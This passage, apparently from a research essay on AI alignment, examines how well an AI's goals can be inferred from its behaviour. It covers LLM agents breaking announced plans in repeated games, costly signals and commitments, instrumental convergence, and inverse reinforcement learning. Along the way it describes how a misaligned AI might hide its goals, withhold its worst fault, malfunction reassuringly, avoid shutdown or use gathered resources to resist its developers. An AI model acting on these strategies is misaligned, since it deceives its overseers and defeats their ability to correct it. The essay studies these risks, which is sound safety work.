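An AI can also state what it intends to do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such statements are when agents meet repeatedly and can build reputations. Groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played ten rounds of each of six games. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, announced their intended actions in turn, and then chose their real actions in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done, rated how much they trusted each of the others, and received the ratings before the next round.

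One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five agents each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each agent gets 3 points if all of them order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. If only one orders an expensive meal, that agent gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each.

In groups of GPT-5.2 agents, 96.7 per cent of actions in this game contradicted the announcement, because the agents kept announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. An observer could learn nothing from the announcements, since the agents ordered the expensive meal whatever they had said. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99 points. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't show by itself that agents are exploiting each other.

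Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had privately planned to do so in more than 90 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game where someone has to bear a cost or everyone suffers a large loss. There, it had planned to break only 4.5 per cent of the announcements it broke.

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the Weakest Link game but broke 61.9 per cent of those it made in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. Claude's honesty in that game was therefore a poor guide to how it would act when it might gain from lying.

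Repeating the game made some groups more honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. But GPT-5.2 agents became less honest over time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the share of announcements they broke rose from 10 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. Within four rounds they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They had become honest but not cooperative, since they kept ordering the expensive meal and still earned 2 points each. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) draws the same distinction by modelling players who gain a reputation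 for doing what they announce rather than for taking any particular action.

Agents that trusted announcements did badly. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, but they ordered the expensive one. Letting it announce last, after hearing everyone else, made its losses slightly worse.

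The instructions may have encouraged bluffing, because agents were told to maximise their own outcome and to state what they planned to do separately from what they would say in public. The private plans are also model-generated text and may not reflect what caused the agents' choices.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on single rounds of the same six games. The models did not do what they had announced in 56.6 per cent of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements rather than letting the models choose them.

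### Giving things up and admitting faults

An AI could back up its promises by handing back computing power or asking for narrower permissions, but a misaligned AI might do the same. Resources and open options are useful for almost any goal, so both kinds of AI would lose something. A misaligned AI with ambitious plans might lose more, but it would also gain more from being trusted.

Patell and Guest show why this kind of payment fails in their model, where a rival may attack a rising country before it becomes too powerful to stop. Suppose the attack would cost the country 20, and dominating its rivals later would be worth 100 to an aggressive country and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained country would pay up to 20 to avert the attack, while the aggressive one would pay up to 120 because it would also get to dominate later. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive country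 would therefore deter the restrained one too. An AI that wants to avoid being shut down faces much the same problem.

The loss is also hard to verify. Developers can check that an AI no longer has access to a computer they control, but may not be able to rule out a copy running somewhere else. An AI that later became very powerful might easily replace whatever it had given up. Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might not even mind being terminated if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals.

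Admitting faults has a different weakness, because a misaligned AI can leave out the most damaging one, that its goals are wrong. If it admitted this, its developers would probably retrain it or shut it down. An aligned AI has no such fault to admit, and both can report smaller faults, such as a mistake in some code, with little risk. Developers can check whether a reported fault is real, but that doesn't tell them whether the AI is hiding a worse one. Bostrom suggests that an AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who studied the failure would trust the next system more.

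Effort also does little to distinguish a trustworthy AI from an untrustworthy one. A long, careful safety report from a human employee shows some dedication because it takes days to write. A language model can produce one in minutes whatever its goals are, so the report may be useful but is weak evidence of those goals.

Training creates a further problem if it rewards the signal. Suppose a good act still lowers a misaligned AI's utility by 1 but spares it a correction that would have lowered it by 2. The AI now makes a net gain of 1 from every good act, even with no prospect of later freedom, so it never has a reason to stop. The same applies to admitting faults or turning down resources if developers reward those.

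### Binding an AI instead of reading it

Developers don't need to know what an AI wants if they can ensure that it either cannot misbehave or would not gain by doing so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that one either cannot abandon it or would be worse off for doing so. The commitment is credible if others believe it will hold.

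Suppose a country in Patell and Guest's model agrees to a penalty of 120 that applies only if it tries to dominate its rivals. An aggressive country would gain 100 from dominating them but lose 120, so it holds back. A restrained country holds back anyway, so neither incurs the penalty. Both kinds accept the penalty, so accepting it doesn't reveal which kind a country is, but its rivals no longer need to know. As with the wasps' facial spots, only cheats would be penalized.

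Experiments with language models support this approach. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In single rounds with no further rules, the models consistently chose the selfish option. *CoopEval* then tested repeated play, reputations, contracts, and mediators that players could let decide for them. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when the models kept changing partners.

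A contract can make cooperation the better choice even for a player who cares only about their own score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the games, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of nothing. Each player therefore gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

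The experiment enforced its contracts automatically, but a powerful AI might be able to escape a penalty. Patell and Guest consider having a country place valuable assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise. They warn that assets valuable today might seem trivial to the country if powerful AI made it much richer, and that the country might take them back by force. In the example, a penalty of 120 stops deterring domination once domination is worth more than 120.

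Limits that make an action impossible don't have this problem, but someone has to verify them. Patell and Guest argue that rivals would be reassured only if they knew that the AI systems they can see are unable or unwilling to help attack them, and that no others exist in secret. The limits would also have to carry over to any new systems the existing ones help build. Training an AI to refuse certain requests isn't enough, because people with access to its parameters can easily undo the training. Developers checking their own AI have an easier task, since they can inspect the computers it runs on and control its permissions from outside.

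Strict limits can also stop a well-meaning AI from doing useful things. Patell and Guest note that blocking every technology a country could turn against its rivals might also block valuable science. A commitment that nobody can override is also dangerous if it is based on a mistake. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to stop the attack.

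Some limits take away very little that an aligned AI would want. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI that credibly commits to erasing any private information it receives. People can't choose to forget what they have learned, so they can't make the same commitment. If the AI has verifiably erased every copy, it can't leak the information later, whatever its goals.

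## How much do actions useful for almost any goal reveal about the goal?

More computing power would help both an AI that wanted to cure diseases and one that wanted to overthrow its developers. Someone who sees an AI acquire computing power therefore learns very little about which of these it wants. The same is true of any convergent action, meaning one that serves a wide range of final goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the most prominent advocates of the idea that very different goals favour the same means. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Their examples include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. A machine that is off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

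### One means, many motives

Someone who watches a farmer turn the soil, sow seed, pull up weeds, spray for pests and fence out wild animals can tell more clearly with each step that the farmer is trying to grow crops. But the steps don't show whether the farmer will eat the crops or sell them. A farmer with either aim would do all of these things, so watching more steps like these wouldn't help the observer tell which it is.

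Acquiring money, energy or computing power reveals especially little about an agent's goal, because these resources are so easy to exchange or convert. A farmer who grows rhubarb in a village with no market probably wants rhubarb, but if the village has a market, the farmer may want anything the rhubarb money will buy. An observer could even wrongly conclude that the farmer wants money for its own sake. Agents with all sorts of goals also benefit from making resources more interchangeable, as people did when they learned to turn coal into electricity and electricity into light, heat and motion.

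Means that serve many goals also make up a larger fraction of the actions agents take than of the possible actions. Suppose 100 agents each have a different goal, and each goal has one means that serves no other goal. Another means, gaining resources, serves 95 of the 100 goals. Only 1 of these 101 means is shared, but if every agent uses every means that serves its goal, gaining resources accounts for 95 of their 195 actions. Someone who sees one of these actions at random has an almost even chance of seeing the kind that reveals least about the agent's goal.

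An agent with an unacceptable goal can hide it by taking only actions that are useful for almost any goal. It can earn money, learn and build tools, just as an agent with acceptable goals would, and keep the results for later. Nobody has shown how close an agent could get to most goals through such actions alone. It might get quite close, because working out how to do something is often the hardest part, and the knowledge required is useful for many other goals.

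An action useful for almost any goal is still evidence against the goals it would harm. If the farmer knows that a brutal government will seize the harvest, growing crops suggests that the farmer is not determined to starve that government. Spraying for pests is evidence against a wish to protect insects.

The method an agent chooses can also help narrow down its goal. A farmer who plants a little of everything behind the house is probably growing food to eat, while one who plants 40 acres of wheat probably plans to sell it.

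The way an agent works might also reveal something about its goal, for example if careful long-range planning were more common among agents with ambitious goals. But this is probably weak evidence about an agent that can examine and change how it works, because it could copy the way a harmless agent works.

### A hundred possible goals

Suppose an observer thinks that an AI has one of 100 equally likely goals, and that 95 of them would lead it to gain resources given the chance. If the AI gains resources, the observer can rule out only the other five goals, which gives log₂(100/95), or 0.07 bits of information. If it passes up the chance, only those five goals remain, which gives log₂(100/5), or 4.3 bits.

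A refusal is nearly 60 times as informative, but the observer expects to see one only 5 times in 100. The average is therefore low:

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits

Identifying the goal takes log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. Watching the AI gain resources again wouldn't help, because the same 95 goals favour it each time. Other convergent actions would help a little. If the AI took ten in all and each ruled out a different five goals, 50 goals would remain, so the observer would have gained one bit.

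Developers may care less about which goal the AI has than about whether it is dangerous. Suppose that 10 of the 100 goals are dangerous and that all 10 favour gaining resources. Seeing the AI gain resources then raises the probability of a dangerous goal only from 10 to 10.5 per cent, which gives the observer little new reason to worry and no reason to feel reassured.

A refusal is much less informative if the AI is unreliable. Suppose an AI that could use the resources fails to take them one time in 20, perhaps by mistake. After a refusal, the chance that the AI has one of the five goals that don't favour resources is then only 51 per cent, whereas it would be 100 per cent if the AI never failed this way.

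Being readable also requires a bigger sacrifice here than it does for a moving robot, which can often make its goal clearer with a slight detour. To stand out from agents that gain resources, an AI has to give up something useful. If extra computing power would raise its chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, refusing it would make the AI half as likely to succeed. The refusal would also mislead the observer by suggesting that the AI has one of the five goals that resources don't help achieve.

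Such an AI would do better to take the resources in a form that suits its own goal and few others. Suppose it accepts credit that can be spent only on laboratory experiments, and only 10 of the 100 goals would lead an AI to do so. The observer gains 3.3 bits of information about the goal, but the AI loses flexibility. If there is a one in ten chance that its plans will change and make the credit worthless, it loses 10 per cent of the credit's value on average. This is much better for the AI than refusing, although a dishonest AI might accept the same credit to seem trustworthy.

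### Many goals, few behaviours

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a general account of how much an observer can learn about a goal from what happens. They call this quantity goal revelation. It is the observer's uncertainty about the goal before watching, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. They prove that it lies within a chain of bounds:

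floor from success ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence used ≤ influence available

The influence available to a person is the most information their actions could carry into the outcome. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of it. The influence used is the information their actions actually carry. Goal revelation can't exceed the influence used, because a goal affects the outcome only through the actions it leads to.

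The floor on the left is based on how often people achieve their goals. If they usually succeed, and no result satisfies two goals, an observer can usually infer the goal from the result. For example, suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and achieves it 90 per cent of the time, and failures look the same whichever goal the person had. The result identifies the goal nine times in ten and otherwise reveals nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor is lower, at 0.53 bits, because it uses only the success rate.

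None of these guarantees works in the other direction, so an agent can have a lot of influence without its goal being any easier to read. In one example, a robot lets a person flip any of seven switches in each of three steps but blocks all four goals the person might have. The person has nine bits of influence, and an observer learns nothing about the goal. If the robot freezes the switches and unblocks the goals, the person's influence falls to 3.7 bits, but goal revelation rises to two bits, which is enough to identify the goal.

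Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why watching an agent may not reveal its goal. Different goals can lead to the same behaviour, which they call aliasing, or different behaviours can produce trajectories that the observer can't tell apart, which they call ambiguity. Better sensors may sometimes reduce ambiguity, but they can't reduce aliasing, because the behaviour is the same for each goal.

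Aliasing limits how much an observer can learn about an agent's goal from its behaviour. If 100 goals lead to only two behaviours, the observer learns at most one bit on average, however skilfully the agent acts. In the calculation about resources, the two behaviours are gaining resources and refusing them. Seeing which one the agent chooses would reveal one bit only if 50 goals led to each. With a split of 95 to 5, it reveals an average of 0.29 bits.

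The paper is about how much power people keep when AI systems assist them, so the goals in it are human. But the limit applies equally to an AI's goals, because the proof requires only an unknown goal that affects events solely through the agent's behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues themselves compare their measure with Dragan and Srinivasa's legible motion, in which the robot has the goal and a person watches.

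The assumptions also carry over: the agent has one goal throughout a limited period, the observer sees everything that happens, and the goal is on a list of candidates with known probabilities. For an AI, the list may be the hardest part to get right. If the AI's real goal isn't on it, the numbers don't measure how much the observer has learned about that goal.

Shared behaviour is not always the main obstacle to identifying a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations with five goals and eight possible actions. Identifying one of five goals takes 2.32 bits of information. On average, observing the agent provided 0.50 bits, while 1.69 were lost to ambiguity and only 0.14 to aliasing. However, each agent took a single action that led straight to a final outcome, so the simulation leaves out the situation where convergent actions would matter most, in which an agent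 can gain resources first.

### Do most goals really favour power?

The figure of 95 goals in 100 was only an assumption. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known mathematical support for a high figure. It defines an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there, measured by averaging over many reward functions. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3, so it has more power.

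In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more options, or shut down permanently. They prove that more reward functions favour going right than going left. They use the same method to show that more favour entering either room than shutting down. The result also holds in many other environments where one choice offers all the options of another plus some extra ones.

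Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the states' rewards are random and independent. Shutdown then has the highest reward one time in ten. An observer who sees the agent avoid shutdown learns 0.15 bits about its reward function, while one who sees it accept shutdown learns 3.3 bits.

The theorems cover most reward functions, not all, and they depend on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to go left or right in the main example. The theorems also apply only to perfect planners, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

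In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to drawing conclusions by counting reward functions in this way. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the ten-state example, suppose Dreamland has 91 states, in which the agent only counts sheep in slightly different ways. By the same count, 91 in 100 reward functions now favour going there.

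A sensible agent would probably see all 91 states as similar and value them about equally. If so, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what it will do, and the argument that it will avoid shutdown is much weaker. The same objection applies to the figure of 95 in 100, because the share of goals that favour an action depends on how we divide up the possible goals.

Thorstad adds that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because although money would help with many goals, other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, an observer may learn more about an AI from what it refuses to do for resources than from the fact that it wants them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account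 of what it means to "promote" a goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires. No outcome is more likely than any other to satisfy the agent, and knowing how much it values one outcome doesn't help predict how much it values the others. Gallow proves that this agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a single decision. If those are its only options, an observer therefore learns one bit from its choice, over three times the average in the resource example.

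With more options, Gallow finds that agents slightly prefer those that leave less to chance. In one example, the agent chooses the most predictable of three options about 38 per cent of the time and the other two about 33 and 29 per cent. An observer would learn 1.58 bits on average from seeing the choice, almost exactly as much as if all three were equally likely.

Gallow also finds that the agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. For example, if it keeps its desires, it can later choose the better of two prizes, but if it changes them, it will certainly choose the first. Even if the agent also cares about the change itself, there are only three possible outcomes: either prize with its desires kept, or the first prize with them changed. If the values of these outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, keeping its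 desires is best two times in three.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, an agent that resists changes to its goals reveals more about itself than Bostrom's argument suggests.

The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize is the best only one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open.

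Gallow stresses that a bias towards actions that lead to further choices is not a bias towards survival. In one example, an agent with random desires can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, make another choice. The agent is more likely to play roulette. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence.

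A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the result about two options compares whole plans, whereas Bostrom's idea is about how plans begin. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with improving its technology. Given any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, as Gallow says, but it still has a nine in ten chance of starting by improving its technology.

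The objection seems right about this example. In the same exchange, Gallow accepted that more plans may begin with such a step, but replied that those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger.

Tarsney reaches a conclusion between the two sides. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and also get a better result, whatever its goal, every agent that cares about outcomes will choose it. An observer therefore learns nothing about the agent's goal from the choice. Real options are rarely so easy to rank, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others.

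Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible options by power can predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Expected value of ruling one outcome out | Expected value of making one outcome likelier |
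|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Both options give the agent a kind of power, but the easy-to-please agent chooses the first and the hard-to-please agent chooses the second. An observer who knew that the agent was one of these two could tell which from its choice. This is another way the choice of means can reveal something even when almost every agent wants some sort of power.

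Convergence also depends on how an AI turns goals into plans. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. If so, studying an AI's surroundings and counting reward functions isn't enough to predict what it will do. We also need to know something about its psychology, including which plans it considers and how it chooses between them.

For example, suppose an AI's best plan for developing a medicine has a 90 per cent chance of success but involves deceiving people, while its best honest plan has a 70 per cent chance. The world determines both chances, but the AI's psychology determines whether it will accept the lower one. An AI with a strong aversion to lying might never consider the deceptive plan. If an AI that didn't know anyone was watching chose the honest plan, that would be good evidence of such an aversion.

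None of these results gives a reliable figure for the share of an AI's possible goals that favour gaining resources. But the lower the share, the more an observer can expect to learn about the AI's goal. The table repeats the calculation for different shares of 100 equally likely goals.

| Goals in 100 that favour the action | Bits learned if the AI takes it | Bits learned if it refuses | Average bits |
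|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 95 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If 80 goals favoured the action instead of 95, the observer would learn two and a half times as much on average. So if critics of instrumental convergence are right, AI systems may be considerably easier to read than Bostrom's argument implies. Even so, a choice between two actions can't reveal more than one bit on average. Picking out one goal from 100 would take at least seven such choices, and seven would be enough only if each split the remaining goals almost evenly.

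### When the goals part

An observer who watches long enough may see the agent use its resources, which is often when different goals start to lead to different behaviour. In the example with ten plans, seeing the whole plan reveals 3.3 bits. If the agent begins by improving its technology, as it does in nine of the plans, the first step reveals only 0.15 bits and later steps reveal the rest.

The delay can be long. Suppose an AI with one of the 95 goals spends the first 90 days of a 100-day project gaining resources and the last 10 using them. During those 90 days, the observer has only 0.07 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, which gives more weight to early moments, would be about 0.02 out of 1, even if the observer became certain of the goal on day 91.

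Learning a robot's target late usually does little harm, because someone can still take the cup out of its hand. By day 91, however, the AI already has resources that its developers could simply have withheld on the first day. Now the developers may have to take those resources back from an AI that can use them to resist.

The problem could be worst when an AI has the most to gain. Tarsney argues that convergence better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would want that much power, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a lot by trying to get it. Seeing an agent seek it would therefore tell an observer very little about how the agent would use it. In a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, agents' choices would vary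 more and reveal more about their goals.

Developers may be able to make different goals lead to different behaviour sooner. If they give an AI credit that it can spend only on particular jobs, it has to choose between jobs from the first day. If half of the possible goals favour one job and half favour another, the first choice reveals one bit of information about the goal. The restriction leaves the AI less free to change its plans. The method also works less well if the AI knows why the credit is restricted, because it may choose the job its developers hope it will.

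## Can an agent's values be worked out from its behaviour at all?

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy in one environment, and so can predict everything it does there, may still not know what the agent wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to find out by inferring a reward function from the policy. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program is given a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward.

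Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described which reward functions fit a policy if the agent plans perfectly. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent gets by taking action a in state s and then following its usual policy. A reward function fits if, in every state:

Q(s, the agent's action) ≥ Q(s, any other action)

Each of these comparisons rules out some reward functions, but many usually remain. A reward of zero everywhere always remains, because under it every behaviour is equally good.

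Some of the remaining differences are only notational. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent whose rewards in four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The agent would act the same way in every environment with either set of rewards, just as a shopper would buy the same things if prices were in cents instead of dollars.

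Other differences concern what the agent wants. In another of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a place called x. It may value only x, or it may also value another place, y, a little and pass through it whenever that doesn't make the trip longer. Its behaviour in that maze fits both explanations.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the agent's policy look best compared with the alternatives. This always gives an answer, but it may be wrong. Amin and Singh tried it on simulated agents in a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They used 100 random mazes and a range of settings. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the largest error in the estimated reward for any square averaged more than 5.

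### Wanting A as a means or as an end

It is possible to move rewards from one place to another without changing what the agent does. Give every state a number φ, known as its potential, and add this to the reward for each step:

γφ(next state) − φ(state)

Here γ, the discount factor, is how much the agent values a reward one step away compared with the same reward now. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this change, which engineers call shaping, does not change the best policy. Shaping and rescaling the rewards are the only kinds of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

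Suppose γ = 1, so the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones. From S, it can go to A or B and then to the end, earning 10 on the last step from A or 6 on the last step from B. Suppose also that A has a potential of 10, B has a potential of 6, and S and the end have a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
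| A to the end | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| S to B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B to the end | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Both trips earn the same total as before, because shaping subtracts on the last step whatever it added on the previous step. The agent therefore goes through A with either reward function.

An agent with the original rewards and one with the shaped rewards behave the same way while the road out of A is open, but differently if it is blocked. The agent with the original rewards then chooses B, because going to A earns it nothing. The agent with the shaped rewards still goes to A, because reaching A still earns it 10. This shows that it wanted A for its own sake, while the other agent wanted A only as a means of reaching the end.

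This is consistent with the proof, because the additions cancel only if the trip ends somewhere with a potential of 0, and the blocked trip ends at A, where the potential is 10. The two reward functions were equivalent in the original environment but not in the new one. Similarly, an AI that gains money or computing power may want it as a means or for its own sake.

### How far observers can pin down a rational agent's values

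A perfectly rational agent's behaviour also doesn't reveal how strong its preferences are. It goes to A every time, whether A is worth 4 more than B or 400 more. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, like the alien in Baker and colleagues' model. A number λ sets how random its choices are. With λ = 1, the agent goes to A about 55 times as often as to B, because A is worth 4 more and e⁴ is about 55. An observer who knows λ can calculate the difference of 4 from these frequencies.

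Cao and colleagues prove that the reward functions that fit such an agent's policy, π, are exactly those of this form:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Behaviour reveals the first term. The rest is shaping again, with −v as the potential, and v can take any value in each state. In an environment with 100 states and four possible actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

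Watching the agent for longer in the same environment doesn't reveal those 100 numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so 100 times as many would cut the error to about a tenth. But their measure of error excludes differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour.

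Economists had found the same limit earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces it to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar on how people make a series of choices, and shows that economists and computer scientists have been using the same model under different names. Economists usually get around the limit by fixing the reward for one action in each state in advance, so that the policy determines all the other rewards. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the action with the fixed reward was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model.

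This works well if the observer knows the reward for that action. But at A, the only possible action is to continue to the end. If the observer just assumes that this step is worth 0, the only remaining explanation for going to A is that the agent wants A for its own sake. If the agent only wanted to reach the end, the observer will wrongly predict that it will still go to A when the road from A to the end is blocked.

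A second environment can provide the missing information. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward function, up to a constant, if they differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the agent discounts the future. With 100 states and four actions, comparing the two policies gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values of v (100 per environment). But if the environments are almost the same, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

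Suppose, for example, that the road out of A is blocked and the agent, still with λ = 1, now goes to B 7.4 times as often as to A. Since e² is about 7.4, A is now worth 2 less than B. With the road open, A was worth 4 more than B, so 6 points of A's value lay beyond it. To learn how much of B's value lay beyond B, an observer would have to block the road out of B too.

Amin and Singh show how quickly an experimenter could learn a perfectly rational agent's values by designing the environments. Suppose there are 16 states. The experimenter first pairs them and has the agent choose one state from each pair. Four rounds identify the state the agent values most, and another four identify the one it values least. For each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If it prefers staying to an even gamble, the state's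 value is above the midpoint of the range, and the next gamble has better odds. Seven rounds of gambles narrow every value to within 1 per cent of the full range, for a total of 15 experiments.

Few experimenters have that much control, as Amin and Singh acknowledge, but even moving the walls of a maze can help. In their example, the agent prefers reward y to reward x once x is 11 steps away and y is 4. If the agent values a reward 20 per cent less for each step it has to wait, and would still have chosen x when x was 10 steps away, then y is worth between 21 and 26 per cent as much as x. Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever its choice surprises the person, they show it what they would have done, and the program tries to learn their values with as few surprises as possible.

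Some ambiguity about an agent's values can be left unresolved. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) compares the ambiguity that remains after seeing some evidence with the ambiguity that a particular use can tolerate. For example, whether an agent wants A as a means or an end matters a great deal to someone who plans to block the route from A to what it leads to, but not if that route will always be open.

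Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much reward could be lost because of the ambiguity. Suppose the road out of A is blocked, and someone has to send the agent to either A or B without knowing which of the two reward functions it has. Sending it to B loses 4 if it wanted A as an end, and nothing if it wanted A as a means. Sending it to A loses 6 if it wanted A as a means, and nothing if it wanted A as an end. B is therefore the safer choice, because it can lose at most 4 rather than 6. Lazzati and Metelli criticise most existing methods for picking one reward function that fits and acting as if it were correct.

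### Any values fit an irrational agent

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a "planner". A planner might be perfectly rational, or it might be forgetful, biased or perverse. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

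Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because that planner can specify what the agent does in all of them.

The table lists five explanations of why the agent goes from S to A. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second, third and fourth "degenerate", because they explain nothing.

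| Planner | Reward function | Why the agent goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10 for the trip through A, 6 for the trip through B | A leads to more reward |
| Ignores rewards | 0 for everything | It would go to A whatever it valued |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Going to A is what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Going to A is what it does |
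| Gets as little total reward as possible | −10 for the trip through A, −6 for the trip through B | A leads to less reward |

The last explanation reverses both the planner and the values in the first. The same reversal works on any explanation of any behaviour. A person who takes good care of their children might love them, or might hate them and consistently fail when trying to hurt them.

This would be a serious problem for an AI assistant that tried to learn people's values from their behaviour, the case Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. They measure the harm as regret, which is how much worse the assistant does, by the person's true values, than it could have done. They cite a theorem that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret would be at least half of the largest possible regret.

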